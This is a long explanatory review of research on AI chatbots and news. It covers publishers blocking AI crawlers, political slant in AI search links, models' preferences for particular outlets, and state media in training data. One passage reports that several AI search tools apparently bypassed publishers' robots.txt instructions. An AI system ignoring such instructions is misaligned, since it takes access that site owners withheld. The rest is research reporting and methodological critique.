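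The exact percentage also depends on how the researchers handled sites with no visits. In some months only a few hundred of the sites got any visitors from Perplexity, and zero has no logarithm, so they added one to every count, which makes the percentage less precise. A second model, which also accounts for blocking by similar sites, gives a fall of 54% to 57%, so it is fair to describe the fall as roughly half.

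### Where the lost clicks go

Zhou and colleagues also tried to find out which sites gain when others block Perplexity. For each site, they calculated the share of its peers that had blocked Perplexity, weighted by the peers' 2022 search traffic. They calculated this separately for peers of similar size, factual quality and slant. A rise of ten percentage points in blocking among peers of similar size went with 52% more visits from Perplexity to a site. The same rise went with 17% more visits when the peers were of similar quality and 4% more when they were of similar slant. The gains were largest among the biggest fifth of sites and close to zero or negative among the smallest two fifths. The researchers conclude that large publishers' lost clicks go mostly to other large publishers, which makes visits more concentrated.

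A gain is plausible, but 52% is much too large to come only from visits that the blocking sites lost. If sites with a tenth of a group's traffic block Perplexity and lose half of their visits, they free up 5% of the group's visits. Even if all of these went to the other sites in the group, those sites would gain less than 6%. The estimate probably also reflects something else, most likely that Perplexity's visits to large sites were growing fastest in the months when large sites were blocking it.

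The team's check does not rule this out. It shuffled the sites' size, quality and slant ratings at random 100 times, and the large effects for size and quality disappeared. But shuffling the sizes also breaks any link between a site's size and its growth, so the size effect would disappear under either explanation.

Visits from Perplexity became much more concentrated. Their HHI rose from about 260 at the start of Semrush's data to about 590 at the end of 2025, equivalent to a drop from 38 equally visited sites to 17. The HHI of the sites that had not blocked Perplexity rose only slightly. Blocking by itself therefore explains little of the increase, and the rest must come from the sites that Perplexity shows or the links its users choose.

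### Whether blocking removes citations

If a news outlet blocks a chatbot, the chatbot's answers may stop naming the outlet but still include its news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six models 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC stories between February 9 and 22, 2026. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 90.4% correctly and GPT-5 85.0%. In a separate test with web search switched off, models got only 51% to 61% right. The researchers warn that models from companies with freer access to the BBC's site had a built-in advantage. A chatbot that can't open the BBC's pages may still find the same facts on another site, and would then link to that site instead.

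*Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often*, a study by the marketing-software firm BuzzStream, directly examined 4 million citations from ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode. It rejects as a myth the idea that blocking prevents citations, though its test was crude. According to PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations* (2026), 70.6% of the leading news sites that block ChatGPT-User still appeared in the citations, as did 82.4% of those that block OAI-SearchBot. CNBC, which blocks all three of OpenAI's main crawlers, appeared 1,298 times.

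These figures show that sites can still be cited when they block crawlers, but blocking may still reduce how often that happens. A site that lost nine tenths of its citations would still appear among 4 million citations. BuzzStream also reports that about 70% of ChatGPT's citations came from sites that block its search or retrieval crawlers. But large outlets are more likely to block and to be cited, so this figure doesn't show how often ChatGPT would cite them without a block. Even with a figure of 70%, blocking could have cut their citations by roughly half.

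A chatbot may link to a site that blocks its crawler because it took a title and short extract from a search engine without opening the page, or because it stored the page before the block. Some crawlers may also ignore robots.txt. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that, in a test that included Grok-2 and Grok-3, several tools seemed to bypass publishers' instructions. The tools also cited republished copies of articles, which a block on the original site doesn't cover.

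### Whether blocking costs a publisher other visitors

In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) examined whether blocking AI crawlers reduces a newspaper's total traffic, not just its visits from chatbots. They used the same kind of comparison on 30 large newspaper sites, 24 of which blocked the crawlers. Their study period ended before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024. In the April 2026 version of the paper, weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking. Estimates were similar across three traffic datasets, including one that tracks the browsing of American households and so excludes crawler visits.

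The evidence for this loss is much weaker than that on referrals. Only one of the three estimates has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and the effect is no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. In a wider sample of 500 news sites, those ranked below 100th showed no fall. The first version of the paper estimated the loss at 23% of monthly visits. PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers cost news publishers 7% of traffic, study finds* (2026) attributes the change in the estimate to a revised method and the use of weekly instead of monthly measurements.

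It is also hard to see how blocking could have reduced visits so much so quickly. Zhao and Berman acknowledge that AI tools sent newspapers few visitors before May 2024. They suggest that people visited the newspapers less because they saw their names less often in AI answers. But blocking a training crawler doesn't change what an existing model has learned, and few readers would forget a large newspaper within six weeks. Some other change at the newspapers that blocked may be responsible, though the researchers found that 19 of the 24 changed nothing in robots.txt except to add the AI rules.

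### Why studies disagree about slant

Three large studies appear to contradict one another about the politics of AI search. They scored different things and compared them with different baselines:

| Study | What it scores | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | News links from GPT-4o, Gemini and Sonar models, spring 2025 | The midpoint of an American scale | Many more left-leaning links than right-leaning ones |
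| *The Rise of AI Search* | Links to rated sites in AI Overviews, 2024 and 2025 | Ordinary Google results for the same general queries | Fewer left-leaning links, more right-leaning and centrist ones |
| Zhou and colleagues | Visits to rated sites from five chatbots, 2025 | Visits from ordinary search | Similar average slant, except for Claude |

All three results can be true at once. Suppose 30% of the links in ordinary search go to left-leaning sites and 10% to right-leaning ones, and an AI system's shares are 27% and 12%. A study that measures from the midpoint would find that the AI system leans left, while one that compares it with ordinary search would find a shift to the right. If readers still click on much the same kinds of sites as before, a study of visits would find almost no difference.

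Both the arena links and the Semrush visits support the claim that AI search leans somewhat left by American ratings, at least for chatbots. But ordinary search also leans left by those ratings. The size of the tilt is much less certain, because Yang's scores misplace many foreign outlets and two of the three studies include sites that publish no news.

There is little evidence that AI search leans further left than ordinary search. The main exception is the data on Claude's visitors in 2025. Yang describes a study by Jaidka and Furniturewala that comes closer to a fair test, with more than 80,000 queries in 11 countries that were holding elections. Their custom-built search tool, which combined GPT-4o with a news database, leaned slightly less to the left than Google News but returned more low-quality sources. A commercial chatbot might behave differently.

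*The Rise of AI Search* reports a shift to the right that may be real for AI Overviews, but the finding is based on ratings for about a fifth of the sites and on queries with no category for politics. It doesn't support the claim that AI search gives people more conservative news.

Yang's data can't establish his claim that the tilt comes mainly from the AI systems and not from what people ask. He bases it on the finding that a question's topic did little to predict the left-leaning share, but his regression explains only 12% of the variation in that share. He also has no ordinary search results for the same questions, and Google might have returned the same mix of outlets.

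## Experiments that change only the outlet's name

An experiment can test whether an outlet's name itself makes a chatbot more likely to cite a story, by changing the name and keeping the story the same. Researchers call this effect source preference. Records of links and clicks can't isolate it, because a chatbot that cites Reuters more often than a small partisan site may do so because Reuters has the better story or ranks higher in the search.

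Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, built such a test from 25 pairs of short news stories. An OpenAI model wrote both stories in each pair about the same event, such as a Chicago concert that rain cut short, so the content was much the same but the wording differed. The researchers put an outlet's name above each story and told the model under test to act as an experienced news editor and pick the story that better met journalistic standards. Models often favor whichever story comes first, so a fair test has to show each outlet first equally often.

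Suppose that a model compares outlets A, B and C in 20 trials for each pair, with each outlet's story first in half of them. It picks A over B 16 times, A over C 18 times and B over C 12 times. An outlet's preference percentage is the share of its own trials that it wins:

| Outlet | Trials won | Trials entered | Preference percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 + 18 = 34 | 40 | 85% |
| B | 4 + 12 = 16 | 40 | 40% |
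| C | 2 + 8 = 10 | 40 | 25% |

The model's ranking is A, B, C. If it ignored names, it would pick each outlet about 50% of the time. A model that always picked the first story would also pick each outlet 50% of the time, so favoring the first story can hide a source preference but can't create one.

### Stated and revealed preferences

Khan and colleagues tested twelve models from six companies on two lists of 60 outlets. One list had 20 outlets each from the left, center and right, and the other had 20 each from the United States, Europe and China. They also asked the models directly, without any stories, which of two outlets had higher standards. To summarize how strongly a model distinguished between outlets, they used the standard deviation of the preference percentages. It is zero if every outlet gets 50%, and about 29 points if a model puts all 60 outlets in a strict order and always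 picks the higher one. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Political list, asked directly | Political list, picking stories | World list, asked directly | World list, picking stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 28.8 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 29.2 | 21.0 | 28.5 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7 | 21.1 | 28.1 | 19.2 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 | 28.2 | 13.6 |
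| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4 | 19.0 | 28.7 | 14.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28.8 | 10.3 | 28.1 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.7 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-Llama | 21.3 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 0.6 |

Most of the models came close to a strict ranking of all 60 outlets when asked directly. Outlet names had less effect when the models picked stories, but the effect was still large. The rankings from direct questions and from story choices matched much better in some models than in others, so asking a chatbot which newspapers it trusts doesn't reliably show which ones it will use.

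Models with strong preferences mostly agreed on which outlets to favor. The researchers suggest this is because the models learned from much of the same web text. Later training also matters, since DeepSeek-Llama and Llama-3.1-8B come from the same base model, yet outlet names hardly affected DeepSeek-Llama's picks.

Khan and colleagues conclude that larger models have stronger preferences. This is true within the Llama and Qwen families, but Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), had weaker preferences than Ministral, a model from the same family with 8 billion.

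When picking stories, all twelve models distinguished less between outlets on the world list, which covers American, European and Chinese outlets, than between those on the political list. Qwen2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the strongest preferences on the world list. The standard deviation measures only the strength of a model's preferences, so this result doesn't show whether Qwen favored Chinese outlets. The researchers had no reliable political labels for the European and Chinese outlets. If a model avoids *People's Daily*, the cause could be the newspaper's country, state control or politics, and this test can't separate them.

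### Web addresses and follower counts

The same outlet can appear in search results as a name, a web address or a social media handle. Models usually ranked outlets similarly in each form, as long as the address or handle resembled the name. However, GPT-4.1 Nano picked Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of its trials under that name and in only 53% under its X handle, @apfactcheck. If a model relies on resemblance, it could rank a site higher for imitating the name of a newspaper it favors.

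In another test, the researchers replaced the names with facts about the outlets, such as their age or number of followers. Some models favored outlets with more followers and others favored those with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favor outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but those with more when it picked stories. Models also often treated an outlet's age in years differently from its founding date, though both give the same information. These differences are hard to defend as judgments about quality.

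### Real articles with the wrong names

Invented stories leave out the differences between real newspapers, so Khan and colleagues also used articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, which collects coverage from the left, center and right. For each event, the model saw one article from each side and picked the best. The researchers hid the outlets' names in some runs and swapped them between articles in others.

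Most models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, and much of this preference came from the outlets' names. The models still picked right-leaning articles when those articles carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. They mainly favored certain outlets rather than left-leaning reporting, but an auditor who saw only the results with the real names might have confused the two.

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found a similar effect in citations. They gave five models a question and two extracts about the same event in 2024, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. They then counted the citations to each side in the answers:

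Score = (left − right) ÷ (left + right)

The score was 9.2% for GPT-4o and ranged from 5.0% to 10.6% across the five models. A score of 10.6% means about 55 citations to left-leaning outlets for every 45 to right-leaning ones. That is far too small a preference to explain the 48-to-one ratio among OpenAI's links in the Search Arena data. The preference could be larger when a model must choose a few pages from many, since the models in this test could cite both extracts.

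Hiding and swapping the names separates their effect from that of the text. If the text adds *t* to the score and the names add *n*, the score is *t* + *n* with the real names, *t* with no names and *t* − *n* with swapped names. For example, scores of 9, 2 and −5 would mean that the names add 7 points and the text adds 2. The real results roughly fit this pattern. Hiding the names reduced the score to a slight leftward tilt, and swapping them moved it about as far again in the same direction.

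The models also had trouble recognizing political lean from the text. GPT-4o correctly labeled 64% of the articles as left or right from the text alone, compared with about 50% by guessing and 99.8% from the outlet's name alone.

An outlet's name can also change how a model rates an article's slant. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (Park and Kim, 2025) gave models the same articles under nine outlets' names and asked them to classify each as left, center or right. The answers shifted towards the named outlet's politics, though only modestly in GPT-4.1. Even invented names such as "Millennial Times" affected the answers. Researchers who use a language model to score articles' slant should therefore remove the outlets' names first.

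### How models rate outlets' credibility

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) asked models to rate news sites directly. The February 2025 version covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. Each model received only a site's address and had to rate its credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it did not know the site. The researchers tested 7,523 sites and compared the answers with Lin and colleagues' combined expert ratings.

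The models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another on average, but at only 0.50 with the experts' ratings. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models mostly summarize descriptions of each site from their training data, which would explain why the models' ratings are similar.

Within each company's range, larger models more often declined to rate a site, and smaller ones more often made mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Refusals were most common for little-visited sites, so a model may give a small newspaper no rating rather than a low one.

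To measure political bias, Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' rating from each model's rating for 2,683 sites, then compared the differences for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. Seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites more generously than right-leaning ones, relative to the experts. The exceptions were GPT-4 and o1-mini.

Subtraction is a sensible way to adjust for quality, but it assumes that models and experts use the scale in the same way. Experts rated left-leaning sites higher on average. A model that gave more extreme ratings than the experts would therefore tend to rate left-leaning sites higher than the experts did and right-leaning sites lower. It would look liberal even if politics had no influence on its ratings.

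All nine models favored right-leaning sites when told they were Republicans, and eight favored left-leaning sites when told they were Democrats. A chatbot that adapts to a user's politics could therefore change which outlets it treats as credible.

### Conflicting claims and repetition

News reports often contradict each other, and a chatbot must then decide which to follow. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with 13 models that anyone can download, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers then added invented sources and measured the change:

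Preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

If a model gives version A a 50% chance without sources and 65% when A is attributed to a newspaper and B to a social media user, the newspaper's advantage is 15 percentage points. Since everything was fictional, the models could not have learned the right answer or the newspaper's politics in training.

Overall, the models favored government agencies most, followed by newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Khan and colleagues' results for follower counts were less consistent.

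Repetition could reverse this order. When a social media user's table appeared twice and the government's only once, every model favored the social media version. The average shift was 30 points, compared with 34 when the two tables came from different users. But when a single table carried both users' names, the shift was only 6 points. The models therefore responded mainly to the repeated text rather than to the number of people behind a claim.

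This could matter a lot for news, because many sites republish the same agency report. If a chatbot opens four pages and three contain the same mistaken paragraph, the copies may outweigh a correct official statement. The experiment used short tables and multiple-choice answers, so the effect on a written news answer could well be different.

### Agents that search for themselves

Most of the models in these news experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The downloadable models that Khan and colleagues tested have at most 15 billion parameters, and the models that Yang and Menczer tested date from 2024. The experiments also gave the models the articles to read, while a chatbot has to search for them.

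*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) tested twelve models that searched the web themselves, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Several are their companies' cheaper models, but they are much newer. The study used 4,822 requests for products, hotels or research papers. For each search, the model received up to ten results, each with a title, an extract and a web address, and chose one or more.

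The team compared items that met the same requirements but came from different sites, and rotated them so that each appeared in every position. All twelve models favored some sites and avoided others. Ten favored Booking.com, for example, and half avoided Expedia. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones.

These preferences could lead to worse choices. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a site the model favored and the better one from a site it avoided, the model typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, it did so 2% of the time. Part of this difference comes from the method, because the team used the same searches to decide which sites each model favored. Other features of a site's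 listings may also have influenced the choices.

A second test kept the listings the same and swapped the sites' names and addresses. In all three areas, every model chose a listing more often when it appeared to come from a favored site. The difference was 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 2.5 to 24 for hotels and 9 to 21 for research papers. In most models, the web address alone produced most of the effect, so hiding an outlet's name in an article but leaving its address visible may not reduce the effect much.

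Song and colleagues tested two possible causes, one of which is a shortcut learned in training. They trained three small models on 5,000 choices between products from two invented shops, rewarding the models for choosing the product that better met the request. When one shop had the better product 80% of the time, the models later chose that shop in 70% to 75% of cases where the two products were equally good. When each shop had the better product half the time, the models chose the two shops about equally often.

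The other possible cause is missing information. If a listing doesn't give a price, the model may assume a familiar shop is cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings made all five models in this test choose the favored shop less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

Both explanations are plausible for news. A search result rarely shows whether a reporter was at the scene or how many people confirmed a claim, so a model may rely on the outlet's name instead. If training rewards accurate answers, and accurate answers often cite the BBC, a model could learn to favor the BBC even when a local paper has the better report. Nobody has yet tested either explanation on news. The percentages from shopping don't apply to news, because checking whether a lamp costs under $30 is much easier than checking whether a newspaper has described a protest fairly.

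### Attempts to remove the preference

Telling a model to ignore the outlet mostly fails. Khan and colleagues told models to set aside their preconceptions about news sources and judge only the article, but this made little difference and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Dai and colleagues tried two instructions, one of which asked the model to analyze each article's possible political bias before answering. The citations shifted further left in nearly all cases.

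More specific instructions can work better. Song and colleagues compared two that addressed the missing prices:

| Instruction | Change in how often models chose the favored shop |
|---|---|
| A web address has no relation to the product's price | From 1.1 points lower to 1.3 points higher |
| The other shop is usually cheap | 7.4 to 22.5 points lower |

The second instruction replaces one assumption with another, and its writer has to know which shop the model avoids. The equivalent for news would be telling a model that a particular outlet is reliable, which would be hard to do without taking sides. Park and Kim instead used software that tries many prompts and keeps those that reduce the effect of outlets' names on the model's answers. They report that this worked well for labeling articles' politics, but they did not test it on citations.

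Some of the clearest improvements have come from changing how models are trained. All three small models that Song and colleagues tested initially favored Amazon over three other shops, choosing it 54% to 63% of the time. After training in which each shop had the better product equally often, they chose it 50% to 52% of the time. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a claim appeared twice. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 79% when the model chose between a government source and an unattributed claim, and kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

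Hiding outlets' names reduces the political tilt, but Dai and colleagues advise against it. They point out that names help distinguish reputable journalism from unverified sources, so a model that isn't given the names may cite more false stories.

### When a reputation is good evidence

A preference for one name over another isn't necessarily a fault, even when the two stories are equally convincing. Suppose that two newspapers report different death tolls for the same fire and exactly one is right. In the past, the first has been right 95% of the time and the second 80%. If their errors are independent, the odds in favor of the first are:

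(0.95 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80) = 4.75

The first newspaper therefore has about an 83% chance of being right, so a chatbot with no other evidence should use that newspaper's figure. But if the second newspaper links to the fire department's list of victims, the chatbot should change its answer. A preference for one outlet becomes a bias when it outweighs better evidence on the page, as it seems to have done in many of Song and colleagues' searches.

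A sound preference should also depend on the subject. The *New York Times* may be the better source on a Supreme Court ruling, but a Vermont weekly may be better on a flood in its own town. Khan and colleagues found that models adjust their preferences to the subject well for research papers. One medical journal won 96% of its trials for medical papers and 19% for papers on computer vision. The subject made less difference for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover many subjects, but Schuster and colleagues found that most models slightly favored a newspaper from the same place as the person or building in question.

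Whether the preference for left-leaning outlets is a bias depends partly on ratings of those outlets' quality, which are disputed. Khan and colleagues take no position on which preferences are desirable. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but warn that lobbyists can capture institutions and that people from marginalized groups are sometimes more credible than the official account.

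Even a well-founded preference can concentrate citations. If one newspaper is right 95% of the time and another 94%, a model that always cites the more accurate one gives each reader a slightly more reliable source, but it never cites the other when both have the story.

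## Tracing answers back to the training data

Khan and colleagues suspect that models favor similar outlets because they learned from much of the same web text. This is hard to check because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their training data secret. Researchers can instead study open training sets, train small models themselves, and look for traces of known texts in what commercial models write. They have mostly used these methods to test whether answers take on the slant of the training text, not to study which outlets chatbots cite.

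The most thorough attempt is by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, a set of six linked studies that *Nature* published in May. They argue that governments that control their countries' media have also influenced chatbots, perhaps without trying to, because the controlled text ends up in training data. They accept that no single study proves this and base their argument on all six.

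### Scripted news in an open training set

China's central government sends newspapers scripts to print. For the first study, the team used 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of President Xi Jinping, and called the whole collection "state-coordinated media". They then looked for the same text in CulturaX, an open training set that was built from Common Crawl and has nearly 190 million documents in Chinese.

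To find copied text, they compared sequences of five words. If no sequence occurs twice in a document, their measure is:

Similarity = c ÷ √(a × b)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of sequences in the two documents, and *c* is the number they share. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match, so an article with 500 sequences would match a cluttered web page with 2,000 if they shared 200. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3 for copying, either from each other or from a shared source. One judged that 86% of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

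About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The share was between 3% and 24% for documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, and highest for those about meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. For documents about soccer and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Waight and colleagues point out that 1.64% is 41 times the share of documents that come from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is somewhat unfair because it counts state-coordinated text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the team searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched, so state-coordinated text was still about 12 times as common.

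Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news site. The sites with the most matches include those of a biotech company and a machinery maker. Some pages contained a copied article, while others contained standard phrases that Chinese officials repeat. A developer who removed every state news site from the training data would therefore keep most of this text.

The study can't show what is in the training data of ChatGPT or Claude, because their developers may use other collections or filter this text out.

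### Phrases that commercial models can complete

The second study looked for the same text in commercial models. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and 1,000 typical of the other text. In January 2025 they gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and compared what the model wrote with the real ending:

Distance = characters to change, add or delete ÷ length of the longer text

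A phrase counted as memorized if the distance was below 0.4. GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for ordinary web phrases, even though the state-coordinated phrases were harder to predict from common word patterns.

The team chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorize, so these percentages don't measure how much state media the models have memorized overall. The test also can't identify where a model learned a phrase. One of the memorized phrases lists the "Four Consciousnesses", the "Four Confidences" and the "Two Upholds", and a model could have learned these slogans from a town hall's website as easily as from a newspaper. To look for whole articles, the researchers also tested random three-sentence passages from widely printed scripts,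 and they report that models reproduced some of them.

### Training a model on scripted news

Neither of these studies shows that state media changes a model's answers. In the third study, the team took Llama 2 13B, a downloadable model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese, and trained separate copies on up to 64,000 extra documents. One copy was trained on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news on the same topics from the same years, and a third on random Chinese pages from CulturaX with the state-coordinated text removed. The team then used the same English data to train every copy to answer questions.

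The researchers asked each copy 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favorable to the Chinese government. The copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time, compared with 50% if the training had made no difference. The 80% figure doesn't measure the size of the changes, but some were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model replied that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles replied that "China is a democratic country".

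Other state-controlled news and random Chinese web pages also made answers more favorable, but less so than scripted news. Even the random web pages had some effect, so part of the shift comes from Chinese text in general. Scripted news and other state-controlled news covered similar topics and dates, so the gap between them suggests that the scripts themselves matter.

The gap between state news and random web pages is harder to interpret, because random pages are rarely about politics. Political articles from independent Chinese-language newspapers would have been a better comparison, since they would have separated the effect of state control from the effect of training on political text in Chinese.

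The experiment also differs from how companies train their models. Models retain recent training text better than older text, and this one was trained on the scripted articles last. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be scattered among trillions of words. The study therefore shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but provides little evidence of how much state media has shifted ChatGPT's.

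Training on scripted news also affected answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese, smaller in Japanese, and smaller still in Korean. In that order, the three share fewer and fewer written units with the simplified Chinese of the articles. English answers also changed. If the same thing happens in commercial models, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English.

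### The same question in Chinese and English

In the fourth study, the researchers tested that prediction by putting the same political questions to commercial models in both languages. They translated the answers so that the judges could not tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants judged GPT-3.5's answers, and GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus judged a larger set.

| Model | Date of answers | Judge | Chinese answer more favorable to China |
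|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2023 | People | 75.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2024 | GPT-4o | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 68.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

On questions that were not about China, the research assistants chose the Chinese answer 52.8% of the time, no better than chance. Two of the AI judges' results come from models that judged their own answers, but correcting the results with a sample of human judgments made little difference.

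State media is one possible reason for the gap. People who write in Chinese may also be more patriotic, or more careful about what they post, than people who write about China in English. A company's later training may have taught the model a different tone in each language. Patriotism is a less complete explanation because several models' answers in Chinese were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea, but showed no clear preference for or against the American and British governments.

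A Chinese developer's choices can affect answers more than the language of the question does. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, gave a more favorable answer about China than GPT-4o did for 99% of the questions.

The researchers had written those questions themselves, so the fifth study used questions from real users. They took 822 Chinese-language prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In September 2024 they put the WildChat prompts to GPT and Claude models in both languages. The answers were again more favorable in Chinese, and the prompts from the question-and-answer sites gave the same result.

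In a sample of Chinese political prompts from WildChat, half asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, 30% asked for information or opinions, and 18% asked for help with editing or translation. Someone who needs an essay about the Party for a Chinese school may want a favorable one, and a model may infer this from the language. The study shows that real prompts produce the gap, but it does not show that the gap misleads the people who write them.

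### Thirty-seven countries

The last study tested whether the same pattern appears outside China. It covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Norway. This leaves out languages that many countries share, including English, Arabic and Spanish, because no single government controls most of the news in them. In January and February 2025, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet answered about 134 questions on each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language.

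The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favorable one. In the countries with the freest media, the Claude models' answers were similarly favorable in both languages, while the GPT models were sometimes more critical in the national language. Waight and colleagues measured press freedom with the World Press Freedom Index, and other measures gave similar results.

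This is a correlation across countries that differ in many other ways. Some languages might produce more positive answers about everything, so the team asked about China and the United States in the same languages, and the pattern disappeared. English writing about repressive countries may also be unusually harsh, which would make answers in the national language look favorable by comparison. The results were similar when Spanish or Chinese replaced English, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese.

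The correlation also can't separate what state media adds from what censorship removes. If a government bans criticism, the country's websites will contain less of it for a model to train on, even if the state publishes nothing. Both are effects of media control, but removing state articles from the training data would fix only what state media adds.

In a smaller test of vaccine schedules from over 59 countries, the researchers found signs that government health advice in training data, like propaganda, influences chatbot answers, especially in languages that few other countries use. They expect any institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, repeats the same wording, and writes in a language with little other text.

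### The rerun on newer models

By the time *Nature* published the paper, the companies had retired most of the models in it, so the researchers repeated three of the six studies (the phrase test, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the comparison of countries) on models from spring 2026. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's article in Good Authority, reports that the findings held. With GPT-5.5, answers in the national language were again more favorable in countries with less press freedom.

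According to the team's page *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models also completed more of the state-coordinated phrases. The ten new models include Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Part of the increase may come from changes in the method. The researchers told the new models to continue the text without comment and let them write four times as much as the old ones. They also counted a match anywhere in the output instead of only at the start, which gives a longer answer more chances to match.

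The original country comparison included questions that a model refused to answer, but the rerun left them out. *Cross-National Audit* reports refusal rates of 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and 33.6% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because about a third of DeepSeek's answers are missing, its result is hard to compare with the others, particularly if it refused the most sensitive questions.

A small gap between languages also doesn't mean a model is balanced. DeepSeek V4 Pro favors China in both Chinese and English, so its answers in the two languages look alike. To address this, the team's *Cross-Model Audit* compares different models' answers in the same language.

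### How blocking changes what models learn from

Li and colleagues counted state media pages in FineWeb, a large open training set built from Common Crawl. Their collection, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. About half are repeats, because Common Crawl often saves the same page more than once.

In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The rest came from public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC. But state media of both kinds made up less than 1% of all English pages throughout, and multiplying the two sets of figures gives a less dramatic picture:

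| Share of English web pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of all pages rose only slightly, while independent outlets' share fell by more than 90%. The 93% figure therefore results mostly from public broadcasters disappearing from the data.

The change came in two steps. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent outlets held steady. In late 2024 the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the second step to publishers blocking crawlers.

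They inferred this from the page counts and did not check when each broadcaster changed its robots.txt file. But the inference is consistent with IPTC's count of sites that block Common Crawl's crawler, and with Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' finding that reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. Because the page counts cover so few large broadcasters, a few decisions could have caused most of the drop.

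Blocking affects training data more slowly than it affects clicks. A block stops new crawler visits but leaves old articles in Common Crawl's archive, and a developer can train on several years of crawls. A model trained that way would still learn from many of the BBC's older articles but from far fewer recent ones, so blocking probably matters most for what models learn about recent events. Developers can also collect pages with their own crawlers or license a publisher's archive, and examining FineWeb wouldn't reveal either practice.

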